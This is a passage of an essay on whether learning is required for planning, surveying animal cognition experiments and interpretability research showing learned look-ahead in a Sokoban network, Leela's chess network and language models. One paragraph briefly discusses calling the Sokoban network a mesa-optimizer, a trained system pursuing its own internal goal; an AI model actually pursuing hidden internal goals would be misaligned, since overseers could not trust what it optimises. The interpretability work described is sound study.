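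Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, offers a fuller defence. He argues that agents must control what they do, so the mechanism behind their behaviour must belong to them. They come to own it by acting on the world and learning what works. In an artificial system, he describes this as a handover of control from the designers to the system. He accepts that this makes newborn babies non-agents. He also points out that being affected by the past is not enough, since a coffee grinder with worn blades behaves differently because of its history but hasn't learned anything.

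Dennett would say this distinction is too sharp. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) grants that natural selection has no foresight and can only keep good variations once they happen to appear. But he thinks it differs from a human engineer only in degree, since some engineers are stuck in their habits and adopt whatever solution occurs to them. Trial-and-error learning has a similar limitation, since the Q-learner in the invest-or-take task could not learn to invest without trying it. In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, Dennett also calls human beings "a sort of robot" designed by natural selection. If a designer's contribution meant that a system's behavior was not its own, our learned behavior might not count as ours either, because natural selection designed our ability to learn.

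Räz can reply that evolution gave us the ability to learn but not most of what we learned with it. This is a good reply about ownership, but it leaves open whether ownership has anything to do with planning. Someone who follows a plan her employer wrote may not own it, but she could still be very good at working out what to do when part of it fails.

### Three things called flexibility

A simple game that Räz uses helps show what learning contributes. An attacker moves left or right along a line, and a defender blocks the attack by moving the same way. Before each move, the attacker shows an arrow. The defender starts with no connection between arrows and moves, and a learning rule strengthens the connections that lead to successful blocks.

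Suppose one defender learns in this way that a left arrow means a move to the left, and a programmer writes the same rule into another defender. Both block every attack until the attacker reverses the arrows, so that a left arrow comes before a move to the right. From then on, the programmed defender misses every attack, while the learner misses several before its estimates change and it starts to block again.

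This seems to favour Dung, but the learner did better because it could still learn, not because it had learned its behaviour. If engineers had switched off its learning before the reversal, it too would have missed every attack. A third defender could do better than either if it had a built-in procedure that checks which move followed each arrow in the last round and uses that to predict the next move. After a single miss, it would block every attack without any change to its procedure.

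So "flexible" can mean that a system learned its behaviour, that it can still relearn it, or that it can adjust to a change without relearning. "Adjust" here means doing something different because actions now lead somewhere else, or because what they lead to is now worth more or less. The three come apart in several cases:

| System | Learned its behaviour? | Can relearn? | Adjusts without relearning? |
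|---|---|---|---|
| Robot programmed for one maze | No | No | No |
| Route finder with a given map | No | No | Yes, if the map is accurate |
| AlphaGo during a match | Partly | No | Yes |
| Rat with a rigid habit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Q-learner with frozen values | Yes | No | No |
| Frozen network that adapts in context | Yes | Not in its weights | Yes, to changes like those in training |
| Swampman | No | Yes | Yes |

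The borders between the columns are not perfectly sharp. The textbook *Adaptive Behavior and Learning* says there is no neat division between learned and innate behaviour, only a range of ways in which experience can affect what an animal does later. The third defender, for example, has to store what happened in the last round, and someone could reasonably call that a very small piece of learning.

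### Planners with a given model

The route finder that receives a complete road map has learned nothing, but if its operator changes the destination or deletes a road from the map, it immediately finds the new best route. The frozen Q-learner learned everything it does, yet it would keep heading for the old destination.

Butlin, who denies that such planners are agents, adds that they have little autonomy, and he seems right about that. A route finder depends on its programmer for everything it represents about the roads. If a bridge has closed but is still on the map, a delivery robot may drive up to the barrier, stop and search for a route again. Its map hasn't changed, so it will choose the bridge every time it searches, much like the wasp in the popular story.

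This is the best reason to want a planner to learn. Look-ahead relies on a model, so a planner that can't correct its model will repeat the model's mistakes. But the case supports only a need for correction, which doesn't require a history of learning. A programmer could give the robot an entirely hard-wired procedure that deletes any road where it meets a barrier, and after one failure the robot would take another route.

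AlphaGo raises a related problem for Dung. Its programmers gave it the rules of Go, but it learned which moves to consider and how good positions are, first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. AlphaGo meets Butlin's definition because of this training, whereas Dung says it plans because it runs simulations. Earlier Go programs also ran simulations. The simplest had no learned evaluation and instead played many random games from each position to the end, favoring moves that won more often. They played much worse than AlphaGo, but Dung's stated reason for calling AlphaGo a planner applies to them too.

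Some living animals may also plan without having learned to. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020), a review of research on bird intelligence, reports that chicks with no relevant experience can get around a barrier by first moving away from something they want, and that chicks can mentally represent where a hidden object might be. Evolution could have given them a simple rule for barriers, so the detour alone doesn't prove that they look ahead. But if further tests showed that they do, it would be odd to deny that they plan just because they are newly hatched.

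Dung can easily avoid this problem, because learning already counts towards a system's score for autonomy. If planning also requires learning, the route finder loses points twice for not learning. Giving it a low score for autonomy and some credit for planning would be simpler, and would fit better with his claim that all five dimensions are neutral about origins.

He could still exclude the goose and the maze robot, because neither changes what it does when its actions stop having their usual results. The wasp is harder to classify. A wasp that finally pulls her cricket in might be using information about the results of her actions, or she might have inherited another rule, to skip the visit after several failures. Dennett warns that one theorist may explain with a single concept what another sees as a list of separate reflexes. The list becomes less plausible as the animal handles more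 varied changes, but no particular number of changes rules it out.

### Rigid habits and frozen networks

Learning does not guarantee flexibility. Rats that had learned to press a lever for sucrose kept pressing it during the test after they had come to dislike the sucrose, much as the goose keeps pulling after her egg has gone. But experience could still correct the rats, unlike the goose. Under Dung's requirement, the rats' habit counts as minimal planning, while the goose's pull does not count as planning at all.

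A network with frozen weights cannot correct itself even in this way. Butlin considers the view that agents are systems able to learn the right kind of behaviour. On that view, an untrained reinforcement learner would already be an agent and would stop being one when engineers froze its weights after training. He prefers to look at what caused each output. On this approach, a system gradually becomes an agent as learning comes to explain more of what it does, and it remains one after its weights are frozen.

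Dung's wording leaves it unclear whether a network with frozen weights can be a planner. He speaks of a "learned sensitivity" to instrumental value, which such a network can have, but he also says that a planner must be *able* to learn, which would exclude it. The ambiguity affects most deployed language models, because their weights usually stay fixed during use.

Some frozen networks can still change their behaviour in response to experience. Suppose developers train a network on thousands of small two-armed mazes. Each maze has food in one arm, chosen at random, and the food is in that arm on every visit. The network visits each maze ten times, and its input includes a record of its earlier visits. If it always went left, it would find food on an average of 5 visits out of 10. If it tried one arm and then stayed or switched depending on the result, it would find food half the time on the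 first visit and every time on the other nine, for an average of 9.5. Training the network to find the most food over all ten visits therefore favours trying an arm and remembering the result.

The developers now freeze the weights and put the network in a new maze. It goes left, finds nothing, and goes right on the next nine visits. Finding nothing on the left changed its behaviour but not its weights. Whether this is relearning or adjusting without relearning depends on whether we count the record of visits as part of the system. Butlin's later definition of an agent, which allows a system to modify itself without changing its weights, suggests that we can count it.

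The network's ability to adapt is itself learned, and it can be as rigid as any other learned behavior. In training, the food never moved during the ten visits, so the network got no practice at responding to such a change. If someone moved the food after the fifth visit, the network might keep going to the empty arm.

It also loses what it picks up when the record disappears. Dung similarly thinks that a chatbot's inability to carry knowledge from one conversation to another severely limits how far ahead it can plan. One of the wasps in Keijzer's account showed a similar pattern. In around 1900, the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham kept moving a wasp's grasshopper over several days. She stopped repeating her visit after they had moved it four times on the first day, four times on the next, and seven times on the last. She changed her behavior within each session, but there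 is no sign in these numbers that she remembered this from one day to the next.

### Swampman and copied weights

Swampman is a chance replica of an adult human, with no ancestors and no history of learning. He can learn from now on, and he can adjust to new situations as well as the person he resembles. If a flood blocked the path out of the swamp, he could presumably think of another way around. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* explains why he troubles philosophers who hold that what a mental state is about depends on its history. On such theories, his thoughts are not about anything.

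Butlin is prepared to deny that swampman is initially an agent. Dung has more reason to disagree, because he thinks it would be implausible to deny agency to an AI system that behaved and functioned exactly like a human just because it was made of something else. It seems equally implausible to let swampman's origin rule out that he is planning his way out of the swamp.

The same problem arises in practice whenever engineers copy a trained network. Butlin says his claims concern particular implementations, not algorithms in general. It is more sensible to read this as allowing a copy to inherit the original's history, because the original's training produced the copy's weights, whereas Swampman's brain has no such connection to anyone's learning. On a strict reading, a copy on a new computer has never learned anything itself, so hardly any language model that people talk to would have the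 right history.

But this reading makes it harder to exclude the supervised mimic of DQN, because the mimic's weights also depend on what DQN learned. Butlin could reply that the mimic went through further learning of the wrong kind, whereas copying a file involves no learning.

### Jays that store tomorrow's breakfast

Animals often seem to plan. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* notes that chimpanzees prepare sticks for termite fishing long before they use them, and in a different place. It is hard to tell from this alone whether they have a later meal in mind. Experimenters have therefore tried to create situations in which neither instinct nor past reward would be enough to explain the animal's behavior.

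In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues published one such experiment on western scrub jays, which store food and come back for it. On six mornings, the researchers shut each jay in one of two rooms, alternating between one where it got breakfast and one where it got nothing. Breakfast was powdered pine nuts, which a jay can't store. Then, one evening, the researchers unexpectedly gave the birds whole nuts and let them into both rooms, which had trays for storing food. The jays stored about three times as many nuts in the room where they had gone without breakfast as in the other.

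A Q-learner would not have done this, because it would have had no chance to learn the value of storing nuts in either room and so no basis for preferring one. The jays seem to have combined what they had learned about the rooms with an action whose results there they had never experienced. This is adjustment without relearning, although it relied on recently learned facts.

In a second experiment, the jays always got peanuts for breakfast in one room and dog kibble in the other. When they could store both foods, they tended to put peanuts in the kibble room and kibble in the peanut room. This makes it less likely that they simply preferred to store food wherever they had been hungry.

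However, a jay might have inherited a rule to store each food where it has not been finding any. Evolution could plausibly have produced such a rule, since jays depend on stored food, and it would explain both results without requiring the bird to think about the next morning. The experiment is good evidence that jays use what they learn about places flexibly, but it does not show that they work out the consequences. Dung gives scrub jays as an example of a minimal planner, and this modest description fits the evidence well, apart from his requirement that the sensitivity itself be learned.

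### Ravens, tools and tokens

One way to rule out inherited food-storing rules as an explanation is to test animals on something they don't do in the wild. *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), by Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath, describes how five ravens learned to use a tool to get food out of a box and to exchange a token with a person for food. The researchers then took the box away and offered a tray with the tool and several useless objects. They brought the box back 15 minutes later in some tests and 17 hours later in others. The ravens usually picked the tool, kept it and used it, and they did the same with the token. They also tended to choose the useful item when the tray included a small piece of food they could have eaten immediately.

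Ravens are unlikely to have inherited a rule about exchanging tokens with people. But the training that ruled out this simple explanation allowed another. The birds may have chosen the tool and the token in the test because both had already brought them a lot of food.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the raven study and an earlier one in which bonobos and orangutans saved tools for up to 14 hours. His model combines two kinds of learning. In *instrumental conditioning*, an animal learns which actions bring reward. In *Pavlovian conditioning*, something that regularly comes before a reward gains value of its own. The simulated animals produced the main results without representing any future event, so associative learning could explain those results.

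A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the food in the box is worth 10 and the learning rate is 0.5. Each time the raven uses the tool and gets the food, the value of the tool moves halfway towards 10:

$$0 \to 5 \to 7.5 \to 8.75$$

After three successes, the tool is worth 8.75. If the useless objects are worth 0 and the small piece of food on the tray is worth 2, the raven takes the tool and leaves the food. A 17-hour wait does not change this choice, because the raven chooses the most valuable object in front of it without calculating what will happen tomorrow.

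*Great apes can defer exchange* reports that chimpanzees and orangutans could select an object and exchange it for food after a long delay. But it acknowledges that, after so much training, the apes may have selected the object just because it had often brought them rewards. They could have exchanged it later for a separate reason.

Lind's model reproduces the animals' choices, which shows only that associative learning could explain them. He did not simulate the scrub jays, whose choice of room had never been rewarded before. The 2020 review of bird intelligence describes the raven results as still under debate, but argues, partly from the experiments with inexperienced chicks, that association alone cannot explain everything birds do.

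Lind also argues that researchers underestimate associative learning in animals, because associative learning models can beat humans at chess. But while AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions in a way that resembles association, it also searches through future positions using rules its programmers supplied. Its success is therefore not good evidence of what association can do without look-ahead.

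The raven experiments show that the birds learned which objects were useful and that this learning guided their choices after long delays. They provide much weaker evidence that ravens can adjust without relearning, because the useful object in the test was the same one that had brought food in training. A more decisive test would change which object opens the box. After training with the tool, the ravens could watch it fail to open the box and see a different object, which had never earned them anything, open it instead. If the experimenters then removed the box and offered both objects on a tray, Lind's model predicts that the ravens would favour the old tool until the new object had acquired some value. A raven that had learned only that the box now needed the new object, and could work out what to do from that, would take the new object the first time.

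## Planning inside networks that were given no planner

Engineers call DQN model-free and MuZero model-based because of how they built and trained each system. A network labelled model-free might still learn to work out the consequences of its actions if doing so brings more reward, even though nobody gave it a model or a search procedure. Dung's suggestion to look at a system's algorithm could then mislead, because the engineers' code contains the training method but not whatever procedure the network has learned.

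### What success at many goals reveals

One approach is to ask what a system must know to behave as it does. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent does well enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, its choices alone are enough to reconstruct a model of its environment.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal, and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state eventually and another immediately afterwards, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The theorem allows the agent a failure rate of up to δ, meaning that for every goal of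 depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose the coffee robot can ring a bell or flash a light, and an experimenter wants to know how often its grinder works. She tells the robot that it succeeds if it rings the bell and the grinder then works at most 8 times in the next 10 attempts, or if it flashes the light and the grinder then works at least 9 times. If the grinder works 90 per cent of the time, the light has a 74 per cent chance of success and the bell only 26 per cent, so a robot that always takes the better option flashes the light.

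She then changes the goal so that the bell matches nine or fewer successes and the light matches all ten. Ringing the bell now has a 65 per cent chance of meeting the goal, and the robot rings it. From these two signals, she can conclude that the grinder works between 84 and 93 per cent of the time. Goals with more attempts narrow the range, and she can use the same method for any action in any state.

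If p is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, and p̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, the theorem guarantees that:

$$\left|\hat p - p\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the grinder, a perfect agent that could handle goals of depth 101 would reveal the probability to within about 0.04, and an agent with half the best possible chance of success would reveal it to within 0.06. But Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only at goals it must reach immediately after its first action need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

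They tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The reconstructed model still became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is needed because a robot that tossed a coin between the bell and the light would always have at least half the best possible chance, but its choices would reveal nothing. The agent also doesn't have to see the full state, which is surprising, since all the states might look the same to it. Cifuentes explains that only the first choice involves reasoning. After the first signal,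 the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, because the goals have no time limit.

The theorem requires very little planning. The robot has to know which bet is better, and it could learn this by making each bet many times and storing a value for each. Its choices would then contain a model in the theorem's sense, even though it never computes what its actions lead to. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

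The theorem also concerns new goals in an environment that stays the same. An agent could contain an accurate model of a maze in this sense and still walk into a new barrier. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

The result still gives good reason to expect that very general agents have much of the information needed for look-ahead. To find out whether a network uses this information, researchers have to examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it works.

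### A network that learned Sokoban

Much of this research uses Sokoban, because a single mistake can make a level unsolvable. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. In the usual version, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a walled area of eight by eight squares.

In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) to play Sokoban. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A layer updates these numbers mostly by combining those of neighbouring squares. The network runs all three layers three times before each move, which makes nine rounds of computation, and keeps its stored numbers from one move to the next.

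The network's training is model-free. No part of the network is designed to predict the next board, and no search runs alongside it. The later studies by Taufeeque and colleagues, which follow the original set-up closely, give a reward of -0.1 for each step, +1 for putting a box on a target, -1 for taking it off, and +10 for finishing the level.

Guez and colleagues argued that it nevertheless behaves like a planner. It plays very well, handles new levels after training on a small set, and solves more levels when given extra time before its first move. To give it this time, researchers show it the same board repeatedly and ignore the moves it chooses. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC network and found that six of these *thinking steps* raised its success rate by 4.7%. The benefit was larger on levels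 with longer solutions. Without the extra time, the network failed some levels that it could otherwise solve, and on these it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

Good play alone is weak evidence of planning, since Hamrick and colleagues found that MuZero could do reasonably well at Sokoban with a search only two steps deep. Improvement with extra time is stronger evidence, because looking up a cached value again doesn't give a better answer. But the network passes information from square to square, so it might improve only because it needs several rounds to take in the whole board.

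### Finding a plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside a DRC network. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Their definition drops the usual requirement of an explicit model but still requires predicting consequences, so it is close to look-ahead as defined earlier.

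They began with *probes*, small models that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations. One probe predicted, for every square, in which direction the agent would next push a box off it, or that this would never happen again. Another predicted from which direction the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe calculated a score for each of the five possible answers:

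$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

Here g is the list of 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square, and w_k is the list of weights that the probe learned for answer k. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score.

The probes had to be simple because a powerful one might compute the puzzle's solution from the board itself, which would reveal nothing about the network. As a check, Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the board instead of the activations, and these did far worse. Giving a probe the activations of the neighbouring squares as well barely helped. The network therefore seems to store information about what will happen on each square in that square's activations.

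Across the whole board, the predicted pushes tended to form connected paths from boxes to targets, and the researchers watched how these predictions changed. In some levels, the network started with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it switched which box would go to which target. When the researchers gave the network five thinking steps, the plan they decoded predicted the agent's later actions increasingly well.

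The network also formed plans in levels unlike those in its training, including some with extra boxes and some where walls appeared or disappeared. The changing walls are similar to the barriers in the rat experiments. Since training was over, the network adjusted to them without relearning.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, much as a doctor can read a patient's age from an X-ray although the patient's bones do nothing with it. The last step was therefore a *causal intervention*. Bush and colleagues changed the activations to represent a different plan and observed whether the agent followed it. They did this by adding the probe's weights for the answer they wanted:

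$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. In 200 levels the agent chose where to walk, and in another 200 it chose where to push a box. They added the weights for "never" on the squares of the short route and, at the start of the long route, the weights for the direction that led along it. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also added random weights of about the same size.

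| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights sometimes worked too, though their success varied widely from one random set to another, so some disturbances were enough to turn the agent away from the short route. But the probe's weights worked much more often, and in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan across the rest of the board changed to match. This is good evidence that the network uses what the probes detected.

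The researchers also tested copies of the network from different points in its training. The network began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well. This fits the idea that it uses the extra time to plan, although two abilities can improve together without one causing the other.

### Does the network search?

Bush and colleagues think the network's method resembles a *parallel bidirectional search*. It seems to work on several paths at once, extending each forward from a box and backward from a target until the two ends meet. This suits the network because it computes in rounds. If a path grows by one square per round, joining a box to a target ten squares away takes ten rounds from one end but only five from both. AlphaZero's tree search, by contrast, only works forward from the current position.

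Taufeeque and colleagues at first disagreed, though with low confidence. They distinguish a *plan*, a sequence of future actions, from a *search*, which generates several possible plans, evaluates their outcomes and selects the best. They found strong evidence of a plan. Their probe for the boxes correctly predicted more than 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead. On difficult standard levels, when they changed the planned direction of a box, the agent's move changed to match in 49.3% of cases. Many failures came when the change would have got a box stuck. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted a success if any of the three other directions worked without getting a box stuck.

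But they could not find any representation of how good each plan was, or of several plans at once. The levels that needed more thinking time were also not the ones on which a standard search program had to examine more positions. They concluded that the network probably improves a single plan rather than choosing among several.

Their study also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box. Each step lowers its reward by 0.1, but the agent seems to have learned to give up a little reward for time to plan. The network's plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early ones. When the researchers trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty, those versions replaced many of the circles with waiting. Giving up reward for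 time to plan would pass Dung's behavioural test, and the study also provides independent evidence of what the agent does with the time.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a second study by much the same group, supports the bidirectional account. The researchers stopped relying on probes and inspected all 96 of the network's *channels*. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board. The researchers identified 59 channels as *path channels*, most of which represent movement in one direction. If the channel for "push right" is high at a square, the agent will push a box right when the box gets there.

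The network's weights show how it builds a path. Boxes and targets raise the activations of the path channels on nearby squares. Other weights then extend the path one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target, and allow it to turn. Walls produce negative activation, which spreads back along a path that runs into them and erases its last few steps. When there are two routes for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, and one soon disappeared. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes remained.

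Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

This largely settles the dispute, because the network does generate competing routes and select among them, but it evaluates them only crudely. The path channels contain no measure of a route's length, even though every step reduces the reward. The network usually takes the shorter route because that one tends to connect the box and the target first, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer one.

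The two groups also differ over how much the agent's own planned movements matter. Bush and colleagues could change the agent's behaviour almost every time by altering these plans, but the first Taufeeque study succeeded in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous count. The second study's explanation is that planned movements affect behaviour only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Bush and colleagues had built levels where the agent first had to walk to the boxes. The second study also found that probes mix the channels the network uses with others that only correlate with them, which makes interventions based on probes less effective.

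Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues go further and call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a term from AI safety research for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Their argument depends on treating the path channels as something like estimates of value, though they list several ways the two differ. The evidence that the network plans internally is much stronger than the evidence about what, if anything, it values.

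The network's design may have helped it learn to plan. Its designers gave it no planner, but they gave it a grid that matches the board, a memory, and several rounds of computation per move, all of which suit a process that extends paths from square to square. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a more ordinary image-processing network trained on Sokoban, and in a DRC network that played a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in any environment.

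Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested language-model agents as researchers by giving groups of them the trained Sokoban network and asking whether it forms internal plans. Du and Chung divided the work of Bush and colleagues into 11 findings, and the agents, working without internet access, recovered 75.8% of them on average. The agents did better at probing than at interventions, and did not find the bidirectional search. The result only weakly confirms the original findings, because Chung is an author of both papers and the models may have encountered the original one in training.

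### Looking ahead in chess without a search program

Chess programs usually combine a network with a separate tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading program of this kind, without the search. The network receives a position and gives a probability for every legal move in a single pass through 15 layers. Without search, it still has a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

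In one puzzle, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A network that looked ahead would need information about h4 while choosing the knight move. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for that information in the activations for h4.

The researchers used *activation patching*. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position, such as one with a piece missing, then copied one square's activations from the altered run into the original run. If this changes the network's answer a lot, that square held information the network needed. They chose alterations that affected Leela's move but hardly affected a weaker network's, to avoid simple patterns that both networks could recognise.

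The square where the third move would land was unusually important. (Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second.) Patching that square in a middle layer reduced the *log odds* of the correct move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the square of the first move and the square the researchers had altered, reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

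They then traced how the information moved through the network's *attention heads*, components that carry information from one square to another. One head often carried information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting a single number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in more than a tenth of puzzles. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. If the third move was by a rook, blocking what the rook heads carried away from its new square often disrupted the choice of the first move, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A simple probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

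Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead was likely. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the other 17%. They also followed only one line of play, so they did not show that the network compares several.

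Cruz (2025) extends this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finding that the network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead. He also gives evidence that it considers more than one sequence of moves. How it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues described another transformer that plays at near-grandmaster level with no search program attached. Jenner and colleagues point out that it is similar to Leela's network in design and strength, and suggest that it may also look ahead internally. That would be consistent with the paper's title, because "without search" means only that the engineers didn't add a search program.

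Leela's developers, however, trained its network by imitation rather than by model-free reinforcement learning. The network learned to reproduce the results of tree searches by an earlier version of the program, so it is a real example of the supervised mimic that Butlin excludes from agency. He could still say that its training never took account of where its own moves led. But the evidence suggests that the network learned to look ahead to some extent itself, rather than only to repeat moves that search had produced. Even so, a strict reading of Dung's learning condition would score it zero for planning.

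### Heuristics that resemble search

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that either network plans. Chess players recognise many combinations without working through them. Similarly, a network might have learned that a knight move to g6 tends to be good when a rook can reach h4. This rule would depend on information about h4, so patching that square would disrupt it, even though the network would not have computed what happens after the knight move.

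This explanation is hard to rule out for any one puzzle. It is less convincing for thousands of puzzles with different pieces and squares, because the network would need many separate rules that all happened to use the same few attention heads. Look-ahead reuses the same knowledge of what a move does at every step. Cruz finds that the network uses similar internal mechanisms for different numbers of moves ahead, as we would expect from look-ahead.

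The case is stronger for Sokoban because researchers can see the repeated step in the weights. The same weights extend a path wherever it is on the board, and they activate the squares that a push would lead to. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call this part of a learned transition model. One could still describe each extension as a simple rule, but a search program also consists of simple rules, and AlphaZero relies on learned guesses about which moves to examine. Whether a system is planning depends on whether it works out later steps from earlier ones and lets the result change what it does now.

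Tests on longer problems can also help distinguish memorised patterns from search. Memorised patterns should fail on problems much longer than those in training, while an ideal search should solve them given enough time. The DRC network falls between the two. The first Taufeeque study adapted it to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved boards up to 15 squares wide but failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps it had. In the second study, the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, and the network then solved a level 40 squares wide. The method it had learned for extending paths evidently worked for much longer ones, but its activations had been too weak to sustain them.

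An even more direct test would change only the outcome the network predicts several steps ahead, replacing a predicted success with a failure and the reverse, while leaving the present position and the planned moves alone. A network that looks ahead should then choose a different first move whenever the new outcome makes the original move worse. This would be the internal equivalent of devaluing a rat's food. Jenner and colleagues came close when they blocked information about what the rook would do on its new square, but blocking shows only that the network depends on that information, not whether its choice follows the prediction.

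Even a network that passed this test might not always act on its look-ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' experiments on puzzles whose solutions Leela's network seems to "forget". It concludes that the network's learned expectations about good moves can override look-ahead even when look-ahead is working normally.

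## Planning inside language models as they write

Leela's network looks ahead even though it outputs one move at a time. Language models similarly write one token at a time, and some researchers take this as a reason to think they can't plan. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes one version of the argument, that a system which takes the same time over every token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own".

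A fixed amount of computation per token limits how much a model can work out before it writes the next word, but that work can also concern later words. The model computes activations for every token it reads or writes, and it can draw on all of them later. If it selects a rhyme at the end of one line of a poem, that information is still available at the end of the next.

Pre-training doesn't force a model to be short-sighted either. The training rule scores each prediction separately, but later predictions draw on earlier activations, so an error on a later word also changes how the model learns to process the words before it. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), Wu, Morris and Levine considered two things a model might learn from this. It might learn *pre-caching*, computing something that doesn't help predict the next word but will help predict a later one. Or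 it might only leave *breadcrumbs*, information it needed to predict the next word that also happens to help with later ones. They investigated this with "myopic" training, which stops errors on later words from shaping earlier activations, much as MONA stops later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions.

### From detecting a word to planning it

Suppose a model writes "an" and then "accountant". A researcher might claim only that a probe can detect "accountant" in the activations before the model writes "an". A stronger claim is that those activations cause the model to write "accountant". A still stronger claim is that they also cause it to write "an" instead of "a".

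Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require both of the causal claims. On their definition, a model engages in *latent planning* if it has an internal representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept at some point after the next token.
2. *Backward planning*: the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

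They use an example to explain why a successful probe is not enough to show that a model is planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict 10 and 12 while the model is writing 6. But the model needs no plan, because it can get each number by adding 2 to the last.

Forward planning alone is not enough either. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and it might never write "Austin" without that representation. But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was called, so it doesn't write "is" in order to get to "Austin".

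### Predicting a story's animal from the prompt

Much of the earlier work supports only the claim about detection. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small probes on models' activations at the end of a prompt, before the models had written anything. The probes predicted better than chance how long the answer would be, how many steps the solution to a maths problem would take, which animal would appear in a story, and which option the model would pick after explaining its reasoning. They also worked, though less accurately, on prompts from a different collection.

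Dong and colleagues call this planning. However, a probe could predict a long answer just by detecting a question that calls for one, even if the model has not planned its reply.

Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe on Llama-3-8B predicted which of four common animals would appear, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) between 0.6 and 0.7. To check this result, they replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from another story, in which the model had chosen a different animal. If those activations contained the plan, the model should have switched to the other story's animal.

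It did so less than 10 per cent of the time in every model tested, and usually the animal stayed the same. The model still had access to the rest of the prompt, so it may have chosen the animal only when it reached that word. The sentences fit this explanation. One introduced "a small, curious fox", where the words before "fox" would have suited a mouse equally well.

### A rabbit at the end of the line

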